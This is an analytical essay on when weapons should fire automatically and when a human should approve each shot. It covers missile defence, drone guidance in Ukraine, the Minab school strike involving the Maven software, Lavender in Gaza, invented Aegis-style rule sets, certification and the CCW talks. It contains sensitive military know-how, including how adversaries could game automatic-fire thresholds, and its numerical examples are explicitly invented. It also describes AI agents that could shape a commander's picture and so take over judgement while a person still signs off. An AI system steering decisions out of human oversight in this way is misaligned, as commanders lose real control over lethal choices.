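A crew defending a city usually has a few minutes to check a single propeller drone, and the check is worthwhile because light aircraft and helicopters fly at similar speeds and heights. The wreck and any interceptors that miss will also fall to the ground. A drone flying at 50 m/s travels 2 km in forty seconds, so a delay of that length could move the wreck from an apartment block to a river, or from a river to an apartment block. A short delay can therefore reduce the harm even when it makes the shot slightly harder. The case for automatic fire is stronger when dozens of drones arrive together, because the operator can't check them all at once.

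A truck that carries a ballistic missile can fire and drive off within minutes, so a pilot hunting it does face a deadline set by the enemy. The 1991 Gulf War gives some idea of p for such targets. Coalition aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 Iraqi mobile launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, later concluded that most of these, and perhaps all, were decoys, tanker trucks or other objects. Faster approval would mostly have led to more strikes on objects that were not launchers. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but a launcher is still easiest to recognise just after it has fired, when a strike can only prevent its next launch.

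### Attack drones in Ukraine

In the common form of terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target on the drone's video feed, then software steers the drone through the last stretch, where hills and jamming tend to cut the radio link. Once the link is lost, nobody can abort the attack.

Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of such drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* cites a Breaking Defense report that AI-enhanced drones engaged targets at three to four times the rate of manually operated ones. The two claims roughly agree, but they may come from the same Ukrainian sources, and neither is based on a controlled trial.

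Even if the figures are right, they don't show that guidance reduces wrongful engagements. Suppose pilots send 90 drones at military vehicles and, by mistake, 10 at civilian vans. With a 15% hit rate, they hit 13.5 military vehicles and 1.5 vans on average. With a 75% hit rate, they hit 67.5 military vehicles and 7.5 vans. That is five times as many vans, and one hit in ten is wrong in both cases. An army could return to the original totals by sending a fifth as many drones, but the share of wrongful hits would stay the same.

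Guidance software could also change that proportion. It might shift its aim from a tank to a bus beside it, or it might keep a jammed drone from crashing into a house. A hit rate alone does not show how often either happens. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the debate about human involvement as "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", and the lack of data on these outcomes is a good example.

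Jamming is a better reason than the hit rate for extending the argument to ground attack. If a drone needs approval in its last ten seconds and the link is jammed, k₁ is zero and the drone is wasted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, but it calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. It adds that nobody can recall the weapon under those conditions, so errors are hardest to stop when autonomy is most useful.

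Another argument for extending the missile-defence case to ground targets is that a slow army loses to a fast one. Danylo Tsvok, who leads Ukraine's military AI centre, said "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making" and called AI a matter of survival, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026). He may have in mind cases like artillery, where a gun crew that fires and drives away after five minutes escapes an enemy who needs 30 minutes to reply. Firing also identifies the gun, much as a missile's path identifies the missile. The missile-defence argument therefore extends best to guns that have just fired and radars that are transmitting, although their behaviour doesn't show whether civilians live nearby.

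However, the reply may be slow for reasons other than the human check. The Cairo Review says Ukraine's digital battlefield maps have cut decision cycles at the operational level, where commanders coordinate larger forces, from hours to under 30 minutes. A one-minute check is about 3% of a 30-minute cycle, so an army with a cycle that long would gain far more from faster reporting than from dropping the check.

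The argument from speed is also weaker when the software chooses the target itself. ARI warns that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. This is less of a problem for an air defence computer, because a ballistic missile follows the same physics over any country.

An uncrewed weapon can sometimes safely wait longer than a person could. Brookings describes an argument for "tactical patience" by Larry Lewis, of the research organisation CNA. With nobody aboard, the machine can hold fire and move closer to see whether a threat is real, and if holding fire proves to be a mistake, the army loses only a machine. A Patriot crew that thought a missile was heading for it could not take that risk. But Ukrainian soldiers often depend on a drone to stop an assault on their trench, and waiting then endangers them.

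### Deadlines that attackers set themselves

A planned strike on a building reverses most of the conditions. The building will still be there tomorrow, so human delay doesn't reduce the chance of hitting it, and k₁ equals k₀. With the other invented numbers from the earlier example, an approval step lowers expected harm unless more than about 92% of the listed targets are genuine. If a wrongful strike does ten times as much harm as leaving a genuine target standing, the limit rises to about 99%. Even if the reviewer also approves nine out of ten false targets, the limit is still about 96%. These figures tend to understate the benefit of review because they count a genuine target that the reviewer rejects as lost for good, when the attacker could usually check it again and strike later.

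Attackers can still create a deadline by planning to hit all their targets at once. Stanley (2026), a Pentagon official, told a House committee that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. The military achieved this with Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan and coordinate strikes. Commanders can use the weeks they save to check targets or to strike more of them.

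The strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, shows what can happen when commanders want more strikes in less time. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. They said the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that this left less time to finalise targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken staff hours, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes.

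Planners hurried because they wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a second day of checking might have given Iranian crews time to disperse their weapons. But surprise benefited the assault as a whole, and dropping one doubtful building from the target list would have removed only about a thousandth of the first day's strikes. Even a 20-minute check of every target would have taken about 333 hours of work, roughly one long day for 40 people.

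### What the Minab reviewers could have seen

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still labelled it a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, as the Slovenian news site 24ur reports in *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

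A reviewer who searched the location independently could therefore have found the error in minutes. It is less clear whether a reviewer could have found it in the official file. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, since a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019. The images may have been older or less detailed than the report suggests.

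According to the officials, the site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven's output listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. They said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, responds that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error.

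The reporting does not establish that a computer decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. Cooper has said that humans make the final strike decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, believes that a human made the final call at Minab, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, but he is outside the inquiry, so his belief adds little evidence. Maven reportedly relies in part on Anthropic's Claude, but this does not show that Claude had any role in selecting this target.

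The public accounts also do not establish how Maven ranked the site, how long the final approver spent on it, or whether anyone looked at a recent picture. The Pentagon has not released its report, which might answer these questions. The old label was in the database long before the assault, so a slower staff without Maven might have picked the same building.

Minab is good evidence that a series of human approvals can fail to catch an error. The process traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If they all rely on the same database entry, adding another reviewer gives little protection. But the case is not evidence for removing the human step, because human delay did no harm there and a fully automatic system using the same database would have had no better basis for ruling out the school as a target.

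The Pentagon had also cut the staff most likely to bring in different information. Its civilian harm teams map the people and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no team member reviewed the Minab site. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians. American personnel had followed the victims' car for about eight hours before that strike, so even long surveillance can fail if everyone starts from the same mistaken suspicion.

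United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though their report is not binding. Much more checking is feasible for a building on a target list than for a missile seconds from hitting a ship, and an attacker who chose the deadline can hardly use it to excuse a missing check.

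### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army often struck suspects at home at night, when their families were there.

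The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition.

The disagreement is partly about what happened before the 20 seconds. If an analyst had already studied the evidence on each person, the brief final approval might only have formalized a completed review. If the 20 seconds were the whole check, confirming that the target was a man would have caught few of the program's errors, since most people wrongly marked as fighters were probably men. Outsiders would need the approval records to settle this.

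The need for speed is doubtful in either case. A suspect at home for the night might leave by morning, so an officer would sometimes have had only hours to decide. But even one hour is 180 times as long as 20 seconds. A hundred analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about eight working days. Ten minutes might still be too little. A missile's path shows that it is a threat, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on what he does and for whom, which an overhead sensor can't measure directly.

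### Approval without control

At a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Their point fits Minab and, if the officers' account is right, Gaza. Human approval can be a formality, which is a reason to strengthen it or stop relying on it, but this is not evidence that attacks without it would kill fewer civilians.

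Approving a ground strike also involves more decisions than approving an interception. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three decisions into which militaries are bringing AI: which target to strike, what kind of force to use, and how much weight to give likely civilian harm. An officer who approves a recommended strike with one click is accepting all three decisions at once.

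Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, thinks the problem will get worse with AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Her earlier essay argued that a human in the loop can sometimes make a weapon work less well, so she isn't committed to approval steps in general. In one of her examples, a drone's video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy", and an intercepted message about fuel suggests a different number. An agent can interpret the discrepancy, direct other sensors to look again, and give the commander one coherent picture. By the time the commander approves a target, the agent has done most of the interpreting.

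Human staff also filter what commanders see, as the Vincennes coordinator did when he kept reporting an F-14. But a commander can question a human assistant, and different assistants are less likely than copies of one program to make the same mistake. Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake, although she considers a ban unrealistic. She accepts that it is unclear how far militaries have adopted them, so her argument is about where the technology is heading.

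US commanders try to keep AI "supporting the kill chain" separate from AI "controlling" it, in the words of Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Davidovic's example shows how AI could move from supporting the kill chain to controlling it while a person still approves every strike.

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. The exemption makes sense because a ship's gun sometimes has only five seconds to respond. But five seconds would be a very weak requirement for attacks on buildings or on people at home, since even the approvals that the Israeli officers described took 20 seconds.

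## Placing human judgement before the engagement

A compulsory five-second pause can't help the crew of a ship's gun, but the captain usually has hours before an attack to decide what the gun may fire at. Under prior authorisation, the captain makes that decision during those hours, and the computer then applies the resulting rules in seconds.

Even when a threat is slow enough to give defenders time to think, they need to settle beforehand who can decide on a response. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

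### How Aegis divides the work

Rules in Aegis, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements, have the form "if a track has these properties, treat it this way". On the Vincennes, one rule labelled very high and fast unknown aircraft as assumed enemies. That rule changed only a label, but others can make Aegis prepare or fire a shot.

Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes four settings for the Aegis weapon system. In manual, operators carry out the engagement themselves. The computer does more of the preparation in semi-automatic, and more still in Auto SM, but a person still gives the order to fire. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets the rules unless someone stops it. A captain can use different settings for different threats at the same time, so the ship might fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles from one direction but still need approval to fire at any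 aircraft. Aegis also has a key that disables the weapons whatever the software is doing.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which CNAS published, like Scharre's report, adds that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. It also shows how the choice of location can help protect civilians and friendly forces. CAPTOR, a 1979 American mine, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it, but it ignored surface ships, no civilians travelled at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

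LOCAAS was a small missile for hunting mobile launchers. It could search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. It tested well, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

### One ship's rules for half an hour

Navies keep their rules secret, so this example uses invented ones. A destroyer is guarding merchant ships in a strait, with a hostile coast to the north and airliners crossing overhead. A friendly carrier to the south sends patrols over the coast, and they return along a fixed corridor. The fleet commander orders the destroyer to protect the convoy and allows automatic fire against missiles only. The captain turns that order into a set of rules.

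| Rule for automatic fire | Main error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Only at tracks approaching from the northern sector, within 25 km | Firing at aircraft near the carrier |
| Only above 250 m/s and below 100 m | Firing at an airliner, a helicopter or a light aircraft |
| Only if the track will pass within 1 km of the convoy | Firing at something that is flying past |
| Never inside the return corridor | Fratricide when a jet's IFF is broken |
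| Never at a track with a valid friendly reply, and a missing reply proves nothing | Treating broken equipment as a sign of hostility |
| Wait up to 10 seconds for a veto, as long as time remains for two shots | Mistakes that an operator can recognise |
| At most eight interceptors without a new order | A software fault that empties the launchers |
| Expire after 30 minutes unless the captain renews them | Firing under rules that no longer fit |

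A track must satisfy all the conditions before the ship fires by itself. If the track fails any of them, the ship can engage it only with the crew's approval.

Suppose a missile appears 25 km to the north at 300 m/s. With the earlier figures for a ship's defence, the computer needs 8 seconds to form the track, and the crew then has 59 seconds before it is too late for a second shot. Using the full 10-second veto window therefore does not change the chance of interception. If nobody objects, the ship fires when the missile is 19.6 km away. The interceptor takes about 18 seconds to reach it, and the operator can still abort during that time.

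Against a missile travelling at 900 m/s, the veto window shrinks to 3 seconds, which is too short for a useful check. The captain's decision earlier in the half-hour is the only human judgement likely to affect the outcome.

Flight 655 was climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots, or about 195 m/s, when the Vincennes fired. The airliner would have met neither the speed nor the height rule for automatic engagement, so this ship would have left the decision to its crew. In 1988, the Vincennes's crew made the wrong decision. These rules stop the computer from shooting down an airliner, but the crew could still do so.

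A damaged friendly jet is harder to protect. Suppose it has lost its radio and IFF, left the corridor and is heading straight for the convoy at 280 m/s, 80 m above the water. It meets every condition for automatic fire. The operator has the 10-second window and then about 18 seconds of interceptor flight to remember that a patrol is overdue. It would be better to let the carrier's controllers suspend automatic fire in that sector as soon as they lose contact with a jet, so that the destroyer's crew doesn't have to work out that the jet is friendly.

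The abort is a weaker protection than the veto window. An operator who has just watched a launch may need more than 18 seconds to realise it was a mistake. A wrong abort is also dangerous. If the operator destroys the first interceptor on its way to a real missile, the ship has one shot left, and its chance of stopping the missile falls from 91% to 70%. For the veto window, the display must make clear that the ship will fire when the time runs out. Patriot's standby order in 2003 failed because it lacked that kind of clarity.

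The limit of eight interceptors also weakens the ship's defence against a large raid. If ten missiles arrive together and the ship has no limit, about 0.9 of them get through on average. With eight interceptors, eight missiles face one shot each and two face none, so about 4.4 get through unless the captain releases more interceptors in time. A low limit makes sense when a software fault seems more likely than a large raid, which the captain has to judge.

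### Watching the system instead of each shot

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, defends this division of labour in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He gives the example of a patrol warned of a threat involving a white van. Any way of deciding which vans to attack will either miss some real threats or kill some harmless drivers, and a change that reduces one error increases the other. Santoro thinks that doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable leaders should set this balance beforehand, which means fixing the harms F and M in the earlier inequality in advance. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because two crews on neighbouring ships should not weigh the loss of an airliner differently.

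He says operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than approve shots. These signs include strange outputs and a pattern of engagements that drifts from what designers expected. The 15 missiles that appeared at once on Echo Battery's screen in 2003 were such a sign. However, a real saturation attack would also fill the screen, so the operator needs another source, such as satellite warning of launches, to tell an attack from a fault. Even a good operator will often notice the pattern only after the first wrongful shot.

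Santoro also argues that if the cues behind human judgement are systematic, engineers can put them into a model. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he doubts that one stressed operator would do better. He rejects last-second override only for an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". Even that is slightly too strong, because Alpha Battery's officers had no extra information when they spared an F/A-18, only time to check the flight data behind the label.

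He would assign responsibility by extending the distinctions that military law already makes between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored known faults would bear more responsibility than one who followed the established procedures in good faith, and a procurement officer who skipped the checks would bear more than one who made them. This is difficult to apply because there are so many people in the chain that each can blame another.

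Records of automated decisions would help. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes that automated systems store their observations, their confidence levels, the options they scored, and the software version in use. Investigators of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown had no such records. The article also proposes a named authority who can override an automated decision in an emergency and must answer for it.

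### Certifying the weapon

Cummings warned in 2004 about automation bias in time-critical systems. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she called meaningful human control ill-defined and proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. Two accidents support her view that people near the weapon are often badly placed to catch an error.

In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The mistake came from faulty maps and a poor review, and the crew bombed the coordinates they were given. In April 1994, two American F-15s over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft,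 who was talking to the fighters, did not know. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

Cummings wants certification at two levels. A senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. Engineers and the military then have to prove that the weapon can find that target and respect the rules of engagement significantly better than people could in similar circumstances. If a weapon ever passed that test, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

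By her standard, the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes against fixed, well-mapped targets. She writes that it goes wrong only when people enter the wrong information or choose the wrong target. That happened at the school at Minab, where the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Certifying the weapon gives no protection when the target is certified from an old database.

She thought weapons that rely on machine-learning vision failed the test, because the software could misidentify a school bus lying on its side, and objects in odd positions are common on a battlefield. Image recognition has improved in the seven years since. Her other objection, that engineers don't know how to test such systems for rare errors, is harder to resolve by improving the model. To be 95% confident that a system fires at fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft, a navy would need about 30,000 independent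 encounters without a wrongful shot. Simulation can supply that many, but only of the kinds its designers thought to include.

Missile defence is easier to certify than a search for vehicles because its rules can use speed, height and course instead of image recognition. Cummings also writes that the United States should stop indemnifying manufacturers against battlefield accidents, so that they share the burden. Otherwise, a certificate might shift the blame from the operator to the officer who signed it, while the company that knew most about the faults paid nothing.

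### Stale rules and enemies who learn them

The computer keeps applying a rule after the reason for it has gone. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which led it to classify the Tornado as a missile in 2003, did not fit the war in Iraq. The destroyer's rules expire every 30 minutes to reduce this danger, but a captain who has to renew them 48 times a day may start approving them without reading them. It would probably work better for the rules to expire after specific events, such as a new flight schedule or a report that the enemy has moved its launchers.

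An enemy can also study the rules for automatic fire and avoid them, but avoiding some of them gives the crew more time to judge the missile. To escape the destroyer's 100 m height limit, the faster missile could fly at 150 m. A radar 20 m above the water could then detect it about 69 km away instead of 25 km, and the crew's time margin would rise from 15 seconds to more than a minute. A missile that slowed to 240 m/s to stay under the speed limit would give them a margin of about 85 seconds.

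The return corridor has no such built-in protection, because an enemy loses little by flying down it. In the Pacific in 1944, Japanese pilots followed US aircraft back to the American carriers. The US Navy responded by making returning aircraft circle destroyers stationed well away from the fleet, where patrolling fighters picked out the intruders. A protected corridor needs a similar check at its entrance. It also needs a changing schedule, or it becomes the best route for an attack.

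Bode and Watts would object to the whole approach because they hold that earlier control cannot replace control at the moment of use. The objection has force when the rules cover a large area for a long time, because whoever wrote them knows little about what the weapon will encounter. It has much less force when a captain has authorised fire at low, fast objects coming from one direction during the next half-hour.

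### Who raises the automation of Golden Dome

A commander who can change the level of automation has to decide when to do it. General Guetlein raised this problem at the Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026, when he described a Golden Dome that people fully control in peacetime and that becomes more automated as the threat speeds up.

An example with invented numbers shows why the principle is sound. Suppose the system mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack about once a year. In a quiet year with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a real attack, only about 0.1% of its alarms are real, and human approval is clearly right. The chance of a false alarm in any week is about 2%. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that week to 10%, then p, the share of alarms that are real, is about 83%.

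With the harms and delays of the original example, approval helps only when p is below 68%, so at 83% the commander should switch to automatic fire. But if the chance of attack that week is actually 1%, p is 33% and approval is still better. The right setting therefore depends on an intelligence estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If shooting down a satellite launch in a crisis would be ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the limit rises to 96%, and approval is better even at 83%.

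Timing an increase in automation is also difficult. A commander who raises the level before an attack relies on warning that may not come. Waiting for the first launches gives better evidence, and one decision would then cover the whole salvo, which is a large gain over approving every shot. But that decision would delay the interceptors for the first missiles by as many seconds as a separate approval would. If software raises the level when it counts enough launches, a fault that registers false launches would also remove the person who might have caught the error.

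Gopalaswamy and Dant ask which engagements the system would refuse, what it would do with a track that could be either a launch or debris, and what happens once an adversary has learned what changes the setting. An adversary with that knowledge could keep everything calm until it attacked. It could also stage alarming exercises until the system switched to automatic, and then launch something harmless for it to shoot at.

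Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write and rehearse the rules that connect sensor to shooter in advance, as governments have done for nuclear command. They support the programme and write partly from the viewpoint of companies that would be paid to do this work, but their main observation is worrying. They found no awards so far for these rules, although twelve companies have agreements to prototype orbital interceptors by 2028.

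A partial answer, drawn from Aegis, is to use different settings for different threats. A president or a named commander could authorise automatic fire for one day against launches from one country's missile fields, and keep human approval for every other launch. The authority would lapse by itself. In a surprise attack from somewhere else, the system would still wait for a person to approve fire.

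### What US policy exempts

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. It exempts operator-supervised systems that engage objects, not people, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers the defence of bases with people on site and of ships and vehicles with people aboard. The Space Review still cited the January 2023 version of the directive in August 2026 or later.

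The exemption fits the destroyer's rule set well, since an operator supervises it and the crew shares the danger. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would probably fall outside it, because they would defend a continent rather than a local area and nobody is aboard the satellites. They could still get approval, but only through the review.

The directive does not require a person to approve or watch each shot. CNAS calls the belief that it does a common misreading, and says the directive sets up a process in which senior leaders accept or reject new uses of autonomy. Santoro complains that in practice it has still encouraged a habit of putting the human override at the last moment. The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the period that commanders intended, or else stop or request human input. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon remain responsible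 for doing so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A missile is always a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon, so a rule that allows attacks on the bus can become wrong within hours.

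Automatic missile defence could therefore continue under the ICRC's proposal. But the restriction concerns intended targets, and in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the system was meant to be engaging a missile. The ICRC's other demands deal better with that kind of misidentification. It wants predictable and reliable identification, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and systems whose workings people can trace and explain. It also wants to keep detailed measures on how people exercise judgement and control. In its view, the legal duties in an attack belong to the people who plan, decide on and carry it out, and those people can't transfer their duties to a machine.

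The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". This is a serious objection to a weapon like LOCAAS, which would have searched a large area for vehicles. The destroyer's captain doesn't know which missile will come, but does know roughly what it will look like, where it will appear and when the permission ends.

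### The UN talks and the November 2026 review conference

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties take decisions by consensus. One disputed point has been where to place human judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target".

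The drafts allowed human judgement to be exercised before the engagement. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the work to a 2023 report, in which the group said states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of an operation. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures included limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, under a responsible chain of command. The destroyer's rule set contains all four limits.

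The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the text defines the weapons, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and sets out how people exercise both. It also lists measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk across a weapon's life. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

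Governments read the requirement differently. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that it does not demand constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to choose the form. Under either reading, a navy could satisfy the text with prior authorisation and a veto, or perhaps with prior authorisation alone.

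The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

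Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of those three can block whatever the group produces by 2028. In the meantime, the existing law of war and each state's own policy govern what a captain may authorise before an attack.

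## How to test the claim that a human makes things worse

A navy that is allowed to choose between an approval step, a veto step and prior authorisation still has to find out which works best on its own ships. It could test all three in a simulator with the same attacks and friendly traffic. To apply the expected-harm inequality, the testers would need to count the real and false threats the ship fires at under each arrangement, and the interceptions it loses through delay.

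### A fair comparison

Suppose testers randomly assign 30 ships' teams, each with a captain and a crew, to three groups of ten. In the first group, the crew has to approve every shot. In the second, the ship fires unless the crew stops it. In the third, the crew leaves the room and the computer applies the captain's rules on its own. All the captains write their rules from the same intelligence briefing, before they see any of the attacks. They should know which group they are in, because a captain who expects nobody to check the shots will probably write tighter rules.

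The simulated aircraft have to respond to what the crew does, so replaying a recorded attack would not be enough. An airliner that hears a radio warning, for example, may turn away. A crew also can't face the same attack twice, because it would remember which track was the airliner. Using a separate group of crews for each arrangement avoids that problem, but with only ten crews per group, the best ones could end up together by chance. The navy would need more crews, or it could have each crew work under all three arrangements in random order, with a different attack of similar difficulty each time.

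Each crew needs to practise its arrangement until it reaches a standard the testers set beforehand. Otherwise the test may only show that people do badly at unfamiliar jobs. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, use "positive human control" to mean firing decisions based on conscious problem-solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the computer's advice. To tell these apart, the testers have to plant some mistakes in the computer's advice, because both kinds of crew will approve the same shots when the advice is always correct.

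Tests also need cases that nobody has rehearsed. Hawley and colleagues report that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and tests can use the same kind of scenario. For example, a friendly jet with a broken IFF might return outside its corridor, an enemy missile might fly down that corridor, or a fault might put the same false missile on two ships' screens. Someone other than the software's maker should write these cases, since the maker has presumably fixed the failures it thought of.

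For every track, the testers record what the computer proposed, what the crew did and when, and whether an interceptor launched at that moment would have hit. They should decide how heavily to weigh wrongful engagements against missed ones before they see the results, because anyone who sets that ratio afterwards can often choose whether the crew appears to make things better or worse.

Suppose a navy compared an operator at the end of a night watch with a program working on clean data. If the operator did worse, the navy would not know whether to automate the decision, shorten the watch or improve the operator's display. Comparing a rested expert who has ten minutes to think with a program whose identification friend or foe (IFF) feed is broken would be just as uninformative.

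Counting only speed is no better. A program that fired at every track within a tenth of a second would win, whatever it hit.

### How many trials it takes

Even a well-designed test can be too small to rule out a dangerous error rate. Suppose a system meets 300 friendly aircraft in a trial and fires at none of them. If its true rate of firing at friendly aircraft were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With 95% confidence, the trial can rule out only rates above about 1%. If each of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war had produced one such encounter, a 1% rate would have meant about 410 wrongful engagements.

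As a rule of thumb, if a trial has no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is 3 divided by the number of encounters, so certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Software can run that many overnight, but human crews can't.

Comparing two arrangements takes even more trials. If the ship fires at 2% of friendly aircraft under one arrangement and 1% under another, the testers need about 2,300 friendly aircraft under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

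Testers need far fewer trials if they test crews only on tracks that the computer has already mislabelled. If one kind of crew approves 90% of these and another approves half, about 25 false tracks for each would usually be enough to show the difference. Engineers can separately measure how often the computer mislabels friendly aircraft by running it on recordings of ordinary traffic with no crew present. If it mislabels one in 10,000 and the crew approves half of those, the ship will fire at about one friendly aircraft in 20,000.

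The shortcut overstates how many false tracks a crew would catch in service, because a crew that sees one every ten minutes will become suspicious. Testers can instead use many crews and show each only one or two false tracks among hours of routine traffic, which also reproduces the boredom of a real watch. But if a doubtful track appears once in an eight-hour watch, a test with 300 of them takes 2,400 hours.

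### What accident records leave out

Accident records involve real crews, fear and weapons, but they are a poor substitute for a test because they leave out most of the errors that crews catch. If crews rejected 99 false tracks in a year and fired at one, a historian working from the investigations would conclude that the human check always fails, although it worked 99% of the time. The records also leave out the computer's successes, because nobody investigates when it labels an airliner correctly.

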